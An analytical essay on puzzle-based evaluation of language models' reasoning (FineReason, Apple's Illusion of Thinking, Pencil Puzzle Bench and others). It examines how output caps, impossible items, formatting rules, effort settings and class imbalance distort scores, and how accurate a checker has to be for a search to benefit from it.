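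Flash's result was probably not a fluke of FineReason's setup. In *MIRAGE*, Lagzian, Anumasa and Liu (2025) tested the same model on another set of Game of 24 puzzles and measured 99.2% accuracy. In their method, a small separate model ranks 20 ways of looking at a problem, such as algebraic or probabilistic, and the main model tries them in order until it is confident of an answer. Flash averaged only 1.13 tries per puzzle, so it had little chance to succeed by repetition. The comparison suggests that Flash was very good at this game, but it is a loose one because the prompts were different, the puzzles may have been easier and each result comes from a single run.

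Flash may have memorized some answers. According to *ReasonBENCH* (2025), the standard collection consists of 1,362 puzzles from the website 4nums.com, ordered by difficulty, and researchers usually test on numbers 901 to 1,000, as Yao and colleagues did. FineReason's 98 puzzles probably come from that hundred. Memorization could explain why Flash beat GPT-4o. But Google built Flash Thinking on Flash, so both were presumably trained on the same websites, and memorization doesn't readily explain why Flash beat Flash Thinking unless the extra training or the longer trace interfered with recall.

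Qin and colleagues suggest a more specific way that a long trace could hurt. Their backtracking models learned Countdown from records of a depth-first search that used a rule of thumb to discard unpromising branches. That search solved only 57% of games, and the models copied its method, including the order in which it tried moves. Increasing their size from 3 million to 144 million parameters did not improve their results. Models trained only on correct solutions could find better strategies, and their results improved with size.

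The researchers also found that writing out every step was wasteful. They trained another backtracking model on search records that left out one step, so it had to do that step without writing it down. It solved 124 of 200 test games, compared with 102 for the original. In the Game of 24, where a solution takes three moves, a capable model might likewise work out the last move or two without writing them down. A model that lists each possibility in turn has more chances to lose track of the search.

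This account fits the broad pattern in FineReason. The reasoning models did well on graph coloring, where a solution may take 24 moves, and Flash did best on the puzzle with the shortest solutions. The zeros in Sudoku are not evidence either way.

Applying this finding to Gemini has two problems. First, Qin and colleagues' solution-only models made many independent attempts at each game, and a game counted as solved if any attempt was right. Flash answered in the ordinary way, with room to try several combinations in its working. Second, reinforcement learning largely removed the disadvantage of backtracking. After that training, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of the games, compared with 57% for the search it had first imitated, and its strategy had moved away from that search. Google says in its documentation that it trained Flash Thinking to generate its thinking process, but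 not how. If reinforcement learning played a large part, as it did for o1, the comparison with a model that only imitates a fixed search is weak.

A simpler possibility is that Flash Thinking gave up too early. The most common mistake that Rahman and Mishra saw in the Game of 24 was claiming that a solvable game had no solution. Arithmetic was not the obstacle for the five models in the main part of their study, since they all scored at least 86% on basic operations but struggled with the game. That part left out three other models that had scored below 80% in a preliminary arithmetic test. A model that has tried dozens of failed combinations may conclude that nothing works, but that would not explain why Flash so rarely failed when it faced the same combinations.

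The failure might also occur between the trace and the answer. 9to5Google (2025) reported that the January version of Flash Thinking could produce longer output and that its answers were less likely to contradict its thinking, so the December version was evidently worse in both respects. If Chen and colleagues tested the December version, it may sometimes have found a correct expression and then given a different answer, or reached its output limit. But to explain the whole gap, these problems would have to account for 35 of Flash Thinking's 51 failures. They would also have to be much rarer in graph coloring, where the same model solved 80% of the puzzles.

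Comparing one model with its thinking switched on and off would remove some of these uncertainties. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a later model, on basic mathematics. The model scored 92% with thinking disabled and 92% or 93% with every thinking allowance tested. This is evidence that extra thinking can be useless on easy problems, but not that it can lower a model's score from 84% to 48%. Basic mathematics also doesn't involve the kind of search that the Game of 24 does.

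The failed traces would be more informative. If the search was inefficient, they should contain long runs of repeated or hopeless combinations. If the model gave up, they should end with a claim that no solution exists. If it contradicted itself, the right expression should appear in the trace but not in the answer. Unlike o1, Flash Thinking included its reasoning in its output, so researchers could have checked its traces for these patterns.

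## High and low puzzle scores with causes other than reasoning

Flash Thinking may have failed some Game of 24 puzzles because of an output limit or a garbled answer, but the published table is not detailed enough to show whether it did. Several later studies describe their test conditions in enough detail to estimate how much such problems affect scores. The effects are often larger than the score differences between models.

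### Puzzles with no solution

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle gets large enough. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers trade places along a line with one free space. In Blocks World, the solver restacks lettered blocks into a set order. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. A simulator carried out each answer move by move and recorded the first mistake. The score was still end-to-end accuracy, because one wrong move failed the whole attempt.

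Accuracy fell to nearly zero on all four puzzles as they grew, but at very different solution lengths. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking on, was almost perfect on a Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. It failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and typically went wrong around the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models do not develop general problem-solving abilities that work beyond a certain complexity.

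Some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment that the model Claude Opus largely wrote, pointed out that at most five pairs can cross in a boat that holds three people. The Apple team kept the same boat for six or more pairs, so every answer to those puzzles counted as a failure, even a correct statement that no solution exists. On a test with equal numbers of puzzles for every size from two to ten pairs, a perfect solver would score 44%, because five of the nine sizes would be impossible.

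In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. They wrote that these need a boat that holds four, which changes the structure of the problem. They mainly replied that the collapse begins at three pairs, where a solution exists.

That defense of their result is fair for the models they tested, but it did not hold for every reasoning model of the time. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of River Crossing, with ten attempts at each. The model had little trouble with a boat for two, in which at most three pairs can cross. It also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which has a simple routine in which two pairs row over, one pair rows back, and so on for 197 crossings. The hardest versions had four or five pairs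 and a boat for three, where no such routine works. So the number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty, and a curve of accuracy against puzzle size can be misleading even when every puzzle has a solution.

### Output limits

Lawsen also argued that the larger Towers of Hanoi required answers too long for the models to write. Shojaee and colleagues allowed up to 64,000 *tokens*, or small pieces of text, per attempt. A tower with 15 disks needs 32,767 moves, or roughly 330,000 tokens at about ten tokens per move. Even 13 disks would exceed the limit. In an earlier version of the comment, Lawsen had put the limit at about seven disks, wrongly assuming that models write out the whole list of moves repeatedly as they think. Shojaee and colleagues removed the towers with more than 12 disks.

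But accuracy had already begun to collapse at seven or eight disks. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, which is 4% of the allowance. Lawsen's explanation is that models sometimes stop before they reach the limit, and the comment quotes one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This may account for some failures, but the Apple team found that with eight disks the first mistake usually came around move 40 or 50, and the length of the full list does not easily explain mistakes that early.

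Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time from the position it had reached. Each answer was short, yet the model still began to fail at around eight disks. It had to get all 255 moves right, and by the pⁿ arithmetic even a small error rate makes that unlikely. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks on and often moving disks back and forth legally without ever finishing.

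Output limits therefore explain the failures on the tallest towers but probably not the collapse at eight disks. It is less clear what that collapse shows about reasoning. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk tower, instead of a list of moves, and reports very high accuracy, though from too few trials for firm statistics. The program is a textbook exercise, so a model could write it from memory. When Shojaee and colleagues put the method in the prompt, their models still failed at about the same sizes. Both results suggest that the models had trouble carrying out a long procedure without a mistake, rather than finding the procedure.

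The Apple team also ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely next token instead of drawing at random from the likely ones. They wanted to show that random draws had not caused the collapse, and the collapse did come at least as early without them. But this one setting can also change a score greatly. On Blocks World with four blocks, R1 solved 44% of the puzzles with random draws and almost none at temperature zero.

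### Runs that end without an answer

When a model reaches its token limit, or *cap*, the grading program usually finds no final answer and records a failure. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) tested GPT-4o on logic problems that used familiar operators, such as "exclusive or", and invented ones. With a cap of 256 tokens, the model scored 98% on problems with "exclusive or" and 44% on problems with an invented operator called ZENT. The ZENT score was lower because the model wrote longer answers for unfamiliar operators and ran out of tokens. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, it scored 100% on ZENT, so the lower score did not show that it could reason only with operators it had seen before.

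*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends reporting the truncation rate, the share of answers that the cap cut off, next to any score. If the score is surprisingly low and the truncation rate is substantial, the tester should raise the cap and run the test again.

*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) tested leading language models on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of difficult Sudokus with about 56 empty cells each. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 each attempted 200 of the puzzles and solved none. In October, three newer models attempted 50 puzzles, with a cap of 100,000 tokens and a time limit of one hour. GPT-6 Astra solved 68%, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 44%.

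Many of the October failures were unfinished runs rather than wrong answers. Opus 5.5 reached the cap on 14 puzzles, and provider errors ended 6 of Astra's attempts and 11 of Sol's. The table shows the scores recalculated in two ways, first leaving out these runs and then counting them all as successes.

| Model | Solved | Unfinished | Other failures | Published score | Without unfinished runs | If all had succeeded |
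|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 | 6 | 10 | 68% | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27 | 14 | 9 | 54% | 75% | 82% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22 | 11 | 17 | 44% | 56% | 66% |

The published 14-point gap between Astra and Opus 5.5 shrinks to two points without the unfinished runs. With only 50 puzzles, even the 14-point gap could be due to chance.

The recalculated 77%, 75% and 56% are probably too high, though, because they leave out unfinished runs, and harder puzzles take longer and so hit the limits more often. In *TopoBench* (2026), a benchmark of difficult spatial puzzles, DeepSeek V3.2 gave up on 464 of 900 attempts, each time after using more than 22,000 tokens. The median correct attempt used about 18,000. A cap of 22,000 tokens would have cut off all the attempts where the model gave up but fewer than half of the correct ones, so leaving out the capped runs would remove mostly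 failures and inflate the score. The provider errors in the Sudoku test may cause the same bias, since some came after as long as 52 minutes. If so, each model's accuracy without limits lies somewhere between its published score and the one in the last column, but the test cannot determine where.

The rise from zero in April is even harder to interpret. The models had improved, but the tests also used different numbers of puzzles and may have differed in other ways, since the account of the April test gives no effort setting or token cap. There is some reason to suspect that the April conditions lowered the scores. The April models also scored zero on Snowflake Sudoku, a smaller, six-digit variant played on a hexagonal grid, even though that set included puzzles with extra clues. In October the newer models solved 96% to 100% of a set from which Davis and colleagues had removed the easiest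 puzzles, using only a few thousand tokens per puzzle. Progress in the models alone could have produced such a jump within six months, but rerunning the April models under the October conditions would show how much of the jump came from that progress.

### Formatting and unstated requirements

Davis and colleagues also tested the October models on mazes written as 30 lines of 30 characters. The model had to return the whole maze with the route marked. Opus 5.5 and Astra each solved 26% of 50 mazes, and Sol solved 12%. Each model returned 16 to 18 malformed grids, nearly always because one line had only 29 characters. Excluding those answers, the scores would be about 40% for Opus 5.5 and Astra and 18% for Sol.

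A missing character may not be an error of reasoning. Someone who solves a maze with a pencil doesn't have to copy out 900 characters, and a user who wanted the route would hardly care about a missing space at the end of a line. But a model that drops a character may have lost its place in the maze, so some of the malformed answers probably contained bad routes as well.

The mazes had a bigger problem, because Davis and colleagues accepted only a shortest route, but the prompt they print just tells the model to find a path from start to goal. Between 14 and 21 of each model's answers reached the goal by a longer route than necessary, which was the most common kind of failure. Accepting these answers would at least double the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra and more than triple Sol's.

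Lawsen found the reverse mismatch in Apple's version of Blocks World. The prompt told models to find the minimum sequence of moves, while the simulator accepted any valid sequence. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding any solution, so models that followed the instructions may have spent effort looking for shorter solutions that could not raise their score. The revised paper prints the prompt without the word "minimum".

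Testers also disagree about how to treat malformed answers. Davis and colleagues counted them as failures, while Shojaee and colleagues analyzed only answers in the requested format. A strict format rule makes sense if another program will use the answer, and a lenient one if the aim is to measure reasoning. But the same answers can get quite different scores under the two rules, so comparing results across papers is risky.

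### A network that only solves Sudoku

A very high score can also have causes other than general reasoning. Davis and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 Sudokus, and it solved 99.999% of the 422,786 test puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme. The network has 800,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a commercial language model.

The network keeps a list of the digits that are still possible in each cell. On every pass, it removes those it predicts are impossible. If that doesn't solve the puzzle, it picks an unsolved cell, fills in the most likely digit and continues. When it detects a contradiction, it starts again from the original puzzle. It works on many copies of the puzzle in parallel and returns the first completed grid, or nothing if time runs out. In about 1.27 million evaluations, it returned only four wrong answers.

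This network has far higher end-to-end accuracy than GPT-6 Astra, but that doesn't make it the better reasoner. It can't read a sentence, and it needed separate training for Snowflake Sudoku and for the mazes. A simple adaptation of it stalled at about 36% on ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which the solver has to infer each puzzle's rule from a few examples. When trained on only the three smallest sizes of Snowflake Sudoku, the network solved half of the largest puzzles and gave wrong answers to 31%. Training on somewhat larger puzzles mostly fixed this.

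The network solves these Sudokus by eliminating possibilities and correcting bad guesses, which many people would call reasoning about Sudoku. But its score is not enough to infer that it can reason about anything else. That inference is more plausible for a language model, because its developers built it for many tasks. It is weaker if they also trained the model heavily on the puzzle in the test, and outsiders usually cannot check whether they did.

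Davis and colleagues also gave the same kind of specialized training to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model about 1,000 times larger than their network. They trained it to write the 81 digits of the finished grid with no working. It solved none of 256 natural test puzzles, so training on a puzzle is evidently not enough if the model can't write out intermediate steps. Bad formatting contributed, since 55% of the final model's outputs were not strings of 81 digits, but it was not the main cause. Earlier in training, only 0.6% of the outputs were malformed, and the model still solved no puzzles. Its answers were right 98% of the time on grids with two empty cells, but only 9% of the time on grids with 32.

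The small network's accuracy also depended on how much computation it could do. It normally runs through its layers 16 times before each decision. When the researchers cut this to one run at test time, without retraining, the accuracy of a version with slightly less training fell from 99.9% to 3.8%. All the failures were timeouts.

Changing another of its settings improved the measured correctness of its steps but lowered its final score. The network estimates how likely a position is to contain a contradiction, and it abandons the position if the estimate exceeds a threshold. A tester who scored only the eliminations would have preferred a threshold of 0.5 to one of 0.6, because the share of eliminations that removed a correct digit fell from 1.76% to 0.09%. This was partly because the search spent less time on positions that already contained a bad guess. But accuracy dropped from 99.9%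 to 72.7%, because the network also abandoned good positions and ran out of time.

### More effort

Commercial reasoning models give users a similar control, an effort setting that affects how long a model works before it answers. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, released in March, Waugh (2026) measured how much this setting changes puzzle scores. The benchmark has 300 puzzles of 20 varieties, including Sudoku, and a program has verified that each has exactly one solution. In the basic test, the model had to return all the moves of its solution in a single response.

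| GPT-5.2's effort setting | Solved | Wrong | No response | Published score | Without failed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 299 | 0 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Low | 7 | 293 | 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Medium | 28 | 272 | 0 | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| High | 62 | 235 | 3 | 20.7% | 20.9% |
| Extra high | 81 | 87 | 132 | 27.0% | 48.2% |

All five rows are for the same model on the same puzzles. Its score rose 81-fold, which would have raised its rank among models. At low effort it solved slightly fewer puzzles than OpenAI's older o3, which solved 3.0%, and at medium effort it solved three times as many as o3.

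The additional solutions presumably come from additional reasoning, so effort differs from a cap or a missing character. Still, the increase reflects how much work the tester allowed and paid for. An average attempt cost 7 cents at low effort and $3.76 at the highest setting. A claim that one model reasons better than another is incomplete without the effort settings. A fair comparison might hold the cost equal or give each model its best setting, and these two methods could produce different winners.

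The highest setting also produced no response to 132 of the 300 puzzles. Those requests all failed after one to four hours, and Waugh suspects that the provider's servers cut off requests after roughly two and a half to three hours. The published gain from high to extra high is about 6 points. Excluding the failed requests would raise it to 27 points, but that figure has the same bias as the recalculated Sudoku scores, since the requests that took longest were probably for harder puzzles.

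Waugh ran each test once and did not calculate margins of error. Each variety has only 15 puzzles, so solving one more raises a model's score on that variety by 6.7 points. Small differences between models on a single variety are therefore meaningless, but the rise from 0.3% to 27.0% is too large for this uncertainty to matter much.

### Permission to check the board

In a second test, Waugh let models make one or more moves, see the resulting board, ask a program to check it, and start over. Claude Opus 4.6, with extended thinking off, scored 0.3% in the basic test and 30.0% in this one.

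The two percentages come from different sets of puzzles. The first is one success in 300, and the second is nine in 30, with those 30 covering only four of the 20 varieties. Waugh also compared results on the 30 puzzles that both tests included, and the model went from solving none to solving nine. The improvement was real, but the small sample makes its size uncertain.

Infrastructure errors were even more common here. They ended 20 of Opus 4.6's 30 attempts, and only one attempt ended in an ordinary failure. Excluding the errors would give Opus 4.6 a score of 90%, or nine out of ten. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking, which solved eight puzzles and had 22 errors, would score 100%. Those scores are not believable because of how the test was designed. Whenever a model stopped before solving the puzzle, the program told it to keep going, until it succeeded, gave up or reached a limit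 of 5,000 moves. A model that was stuck but did not give up would often continue until an infrastructure error ended the attempt. Most of the errors may therefore have been failures to solve the puzzle, and Opus 4.6's published score of 30.0% is probably more accurate than 90%.

It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from the feedback, because an interactive attempt gave the model many more chances to work through the puzzle. The average cost of an attempt rose from 5 cents to $10.89. A fairer test of feedback would compare two interactive runs of similar length, one with the checking program and one without. GPT-5.2 with no reasoning effort solved none of the 30 puzzles interactively, so access to the program was not enough by itself.

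Interactive checking can also change which model comes out ahead. Waugh gave 84 of the same puzzles to GPT-5.2 at its highest effort and to Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, in both tests:

| Model | All moves at once | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 28.6% (24) | 33.3% (28) |
| GPT-5.2, extra high effort | 20.2% (17) | 56.0% (47) |

Opus 4.6 solved only seven more puzzles than GPT-5.2 in the basic test, and GPT-5.2's timeouts may have caused the difference. GPT-5.2's lead in the interactive test is much larger, although errors ended about a third of each model's attempts there. When the ranking of two models reversed from one kind of puzzle to another, Chen and colleagues attributed the reversal to the use of end-to-end accuracy. Here the ranking of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 reversed on the same puzzles, with solutions counted the same way, after a change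 in what the models were allowed to do.

The checking program applies a list of rules for each variety. If a move breaks one, the program reports which rule and where, for example "Duplicate number in row". It checks local rules like this one first, then rules about the whole board, such as whether every cell is filled. It checks each step but does not look ahead, so it would accept the 1 that creates a dead end in FineReason's example Sudoku. To avoid such moves, a model has to determine for itself whether a position that breaks no rule can still lead to a solution.

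## State checking: can this position still be solved?

In FineReason's state-checking test, models judge whether a puzzle can still be solved from a given state. Chen and colleagues sampled 500 states for each kind of puzzle from different depths of its search trees. For Sudoku, graph coloring and the Game of 24, half of the states were solvable and half were dead ends.

The model receives the rules and a position and must choose between "Solvable" and "Unsolvable". The prompt also includes a hint, a possible next state already known from the search to be a dead end.

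### A dead end that breaks no rule

FineReason's example Sudoku comes from a full prompt printed in the paper's appendix. The top seven rows are complete, and the last three look like this:

```
column    1 2 3   4 5 6   7 8 9

row 7     8 7 2   6 9 3   5 4 1
row 8     3 6 .   . 5 .   . 7 2
row 9     . . .   . . 4   3 8 .
```

The hint is the same grid with a 1 in the third cell of row 8. This move leaves no place for a 1 in the sixth column. The third column also shows that the grid can't be solved. It lacks only a 1 and a 4, so if the 1 goes in row 8, the 4 has to go in row 9, which already has a 4.

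The model has to judge the position without the 1, and the correct answer is "Solvable". Six of the ten empty cells are the only gap in their column, so each takes the column's missing digit. The other four are in the third and fourth columns, and the digits already in rows 8 and 9 determine where each missing digit goes. The completed rows are 3 6 4 8 5 1 9 7 2 and 9 5 1 7 2 4 3 8 6.

A solver who only compares the digits already on the grid finds nothing wrong with either the position or the hint. To tell them apart, the solver has to look ahead to what the empty cells can still hold. Chen and colleagues want the test to cover both skills, but they don't report separate scores for dead ends with and without a visible violation. A low score could therefore mean that a model overlooks duplicates or that it doesn't look ahead.

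*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) draws a similar distinction for written reasoning. A step that merely restates the problem is correct, but it may not make the model any more likely to reach the answer. That likelihood depends on the model, whereas a Sudoku position is solvable or not regardless of the solver.

Dead ends also differ in how well hidden they are. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) offers a way to measure this for false claims about logic grid puzzles. If C is the set of clues and a is the claim, the cost of refuting the claim is

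min_k(a) = the size of the smallest subset of C that, together with a, has no solution.

If each row, column and box of a Sudoku counts as one clue, refuting the false 1 takes two clues, the third column and the ninth row. Chen and colleagues measured difficulty more simply, by the number of empty cells, and found that models were more often right about fuller grids. But a contradiction can be obvious in a fairly empty grid and take many clues to find in a fuller one.

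### A perfect checker could solve the puzzle

Suppose a program could always determine whether a Sudoku position was solvable. Someone who knew only how to write digits in cells could use it to solve any puzzle. They would write a 1 in the first empty cell and check the result with the program. If the position was unsolvable, they would try a 2, and so on. At least one of the nine digits must keep a solvable puzzle solvable, so eight checks per cell are always enough. A grid with 47 empty cells would take at most 47 × 8 = 376 checks, and they would never have to undo more than the last digit. With a similar program, the Game of 24 would take at most 35 + 17 + 5 = 57 checks.

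State checking therefore poses the whole remaining puzzle as a yes-or-no question. A model may fail it because of trouble with planning, execution or reading the grid, the same problems that may keep it from finishing a puzzle.

Checking whether a position can still be solved is much harder than checking a finished answer. A program can check a finished graph coloring by comparing the two ends of every edge, but for a partial coloring it also has to find out whether the remaining vertices can be validly colored.

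A single completed grid proves that a state is solvable, but proving that it is a dead end requires ruling out every completion. That may take a short argument, as in the example, or a long search.

The test does have two advantages over counting solved puzzles. Testers can choose how much of the puzzle is left, so a model that can't place fifty digits without a mistake can still be tested on the last ten. They can also ask about positions that can no longer be solved, which a solver often reaches but an ordinary puzzle test never presents.

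### What the six models scored

The table gives the accuracy of each model, with a last row for a program that always answers "unsolvable".

| Model | Sudoku | Graph coloring | Game of 24 | Grid puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 81.0% | 94.6% | 97.4% | 88.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 69.2% | 92.6% | 96.0% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.4% | 56.8% | 93.4% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 56.4% | 82.6% | 52.4% |
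| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 51.6% | 58.6% | 88.2% | 40.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 52.2% | 56.4% | 42.6% |
| Always "unsolvable" | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 81.2% |

On Sudoku, the four general-purpose models did about as well as random guessing. The two reasoning models did clearly better, although neither had solved any Sudoku puzzles end to end.

Accuracy doesn't show which mistakes a model made. Chen and colleagues also report recall, the share of dead ends that a model caught, and precision, the share of its "unsolvable" verdicts that were right. The next table gives the Sudoku results as numbers of states.

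| Model | Dead ends caught (of 250) | Solvable states recognized (of 250) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 183 (73.2%) | 222 | 86.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 218 (87.2%) | 128 | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8 (3.2%) | 244 | 57.1% |
| GPT-4o | 16 (6.4%) | 246 | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 12 (4.8%) | 246 | 75.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 70 (28.0%) | 175 | 49.0% |

GPT-4o labeled only 20 of the 500 states unsolvable. Chen and colleagues describe this as over-optimism on tasks beyond a model's ability, and they take its 80% precision as a sign that it uses the label only when very confident. That precision is a rough estimate because it is based on just 20 labels. Flash Thinking had the opposite bias and labeled almost half of the solvable states unsolvable.

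In the Game of 24, Flash Thinking wrongly judged only about seven of the 250 solvable states to be unsolvable. This is some evidence that giving up on solvable games was not why it scored below Flash end to end, although many of the sampled states were closer to the solution than a new puzzle is.

The equal split between solvable states and dead ends also makes checking look easier than it is in a real search, where dead ends are usually far more common. Suppose four of the 36 first moves in a Game of 24 keep the puzzle solvable. Flash Thinking identified 94.8% of dead ends in the test, so it would accept one or two of the other 32 moves along with nearly all of the four good ones. About 30% of the states it accepted would then be dead ends, compared with 5% in the test.

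Chen and colleagues reviewed o1's mistakes by hand and found that it had most often misused the information it was given. In one grid puzzle, a clue listed Joey's cake and the $125 cake as different cakes, but o1 still gave Joey the $125 cake. In other cases it overlooked alternative paths, missed a conflict, invented a constraint, or reasoned correctly and then stated the wrong conclusion. In a few cases it didn't follow the instructions. Several of these errors could also spoil an attempt to solve the whole puzzle.

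### The grid-puzzle baseline

Of the 500 grid-puzzle states, 406 were dead ends, because the researchers found only 94 solvable states that had a dead-end child. The paper lists 50% as the random baseline, which is correct for a coin toss, but a program that always answers "unsolvable" scores 81.2%. The reasoning models beat that score by less than eight percentage points.

*Balanced accuracy* is a fairer score. It averages the share of dead ends caught and the share of solvable states recognized, so a program that always gives the same answer gets 50%.

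| Model | Published accuracy | Dead ends caught (of 406) | Solvable states recognized (of 94) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 89.0% | 372 | 73 | 84.6% |
| o1 | 88.8% | 381 | 63 | 80.4% |
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 194 | 68 | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37.4% | 99 | 88 | 59.0% |
| Always "unsolvable" | 81.2% | 406 | 0 | 50.0% |

Flash's published score looks worse than guessing, mainly because Flash tended to answer "solvable" and most positions in the test were unsolvable. Its balanced accuracy, which corrects for this imbalance, is nine points better than guessing and almost the same as GPT-4o's. The imbalance doesn't affect the other three puzzles.

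### Right verdicts without reasons

Chen and colleagues object that a model can be right for the wrong reasons. This objection applies more strongly to state checking than to finished puzzles, because a guess between two verdicts is right half the time. A model can answer "solvable" without showing a solution, and it may have overlooked a possible contradiction that a better solver would have had to rule out.

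Researchers have studied this problem more closely in Boolean satisfiability. A formula in this field is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, and it is satisfiable if some choice of values meets every condition. A Sudoku position can be translated into such a formula, which is satisfiable exactly when the position is solvable.

*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested models on random formulas with 75 variables. With 3.5 conditions per variable, nearly all random formulas are satisfiable, and most models scored close to 100%. With five or more conditions per variable, nearly all are unsatisfiable, and most models' accuracy fell toward zero because they answered "satisfiable" almost regardless of the formula. The accuracy of GPT-5 and o1 fell much less.

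Other researchers found the same bias in Meta's Llama models. In *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026), Llama3-70B claimed to have a solution for 80% of unsatisfiable formulas. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026), the later Llama-3.3-70B classified 88.3% of unsatisfiable formulas as satisfiable.

One remedy, used in *Evaluating Robustness*, is to require a *witness*, a set of values that a program can check. For a Sudoku, the witness would be the completed grid. This rules out lucky guesses of "solvable" but not of "unsolvable", because an unsolvable position has no completed grid.

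To deal with both problems, Zhang and colleagues turned each unsatisfiable formula into a satisfiable one with a single small edit, such as reversing one variable in one condition, and gave credit only if a model judged both formulas correctly. A model that always answers "satisfiable" gets 50% accuracy but a pair score of zero, and random guessing gets a pair score of 25%. On formulas with 25 or more variables, every model except GPT-5 had an accuracy of about 50%, and the pair scores of the general-purpose models were often below 20%. GPT-5 scored 79% with 25 variables. It scored 35% with 50 variables, but only about a fifth of its runs finished, so that score reflects time limits as much as reasoning.

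FineReason's search trees already contain such pairs. The Sudoku in the prompt and its dead-end child differ by one digit, and a tester could ask about both. GPT-4o caught 6.4% of the dead ends, so if the Sudoku states had been paired, it could have judged both states correctly in at most 6.4% of pairs. For o1, the same reasoning gives a pair score between 62% and 73%.

### Models that judged their own search

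Researchers used models to judge puzzle states before anyone tested that ability separately. In 2023, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 propose moves in the Game of 24 and rate each resulting state as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". To rate a state, GPT-4 could try a few combinations, such as 5 + 5 + 14 = 24, or use common sense, for example that 1, 2 and 3 are too small to make 24. The program collected three ratings per state and kept the five best states after each move. The method solved 74% of the games, compared with 4% when GPT-4 wrote out a single chain of reasoning.

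Part of the gain came from trying more possibilities, since in 49% of the games at least one of 100 ordinary attempts was right. The ratings only had to keep at least one solvable state among the five.

On 5×5 crosswords, the ratings were sometimes harmful. GPT-4 took the obsolete word "agend" for a misspelling, so the search could prune a correct grid. With pruning, the program solved four of 20 crosswords. Without pruning, it also reached the solution in four, including three that the pruned search had failed to solve within its limit of 100 steps. But without the ratings it could not identify which grid to submit, so it returned only one correct solution.

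*LLM-First Search* (2025) replaced the three labels with a number. It prompts a model to estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, of solving a Sudoku from the current board, and then to decide whether to continue or switch to another board. The estimates let the search rank boards even when it can't determine whether they are solvable, but they are useful only if solvable boards tend to get higher estimates.

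Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on the easier task of checking finished answers. GPT-4's graph-coloring score fell from 16% to 2% after it reviewed its own work, because it rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings. It judged 72.4% of the 500 colorings correctly, but 382 of the colorings were wrong, so always answering "wrong" would have scored 76.4%.

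GPT-4 was better at checking the Game of 24, with 87.0% accuracy, but it rejected about a fifth of the correct answers. Sometimes it worked out that an expression equaled 24 and then marked it wrong. Reviewing its own answers lowered its score on the Game of 24 from 5% to 3% but raised its score on Blocks World from 40% to 55%. When a program did the checking and GPT-4 guessed up to 25 times, it solved 42% of the Game of 24 puzzles.

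GPT-4 was too strict when checking finished colorings and GPT-4o was too lenient when checking unfinished Sudokus, so a model's bias on one checking task is evidently a poor predictor of its bias on another.

### How accurate a checker has to be

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, worked out when imperfect checking helps. In their model, a solver proposes a move, checks the result, and tries again if the check fails. Let p be the chance that a proposed move keeps the puzzle solvable, r the share of good moves that the checker wrongly rejects, and a the share of bad moves that it wrongly accepts. With unlimited retries, the chance that an accepted move is good is

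q = p(1 − r) ÷ [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a],

and the chance of finishing an n-step puzzle is qⁿ. This beats the unchecked pⁿ whenever r + a is less than 1, which only requires the checker to be better than random. The average number of moves the solver has to try is n ÷ [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a].

The table applies these formulas to the Sudoku error rates from FineReason, for a solver with p = 0.99 and 50 steps.

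| Checker | Wrongly rejects | Wrongly accepts | Chance of finishing | Moves tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 61% | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.6% | 93.6% | 62% | 51 |
| o1 | 11.2% | 26.8% | 86% | 57 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 48.8% | 12.8% | 88% | 98 |

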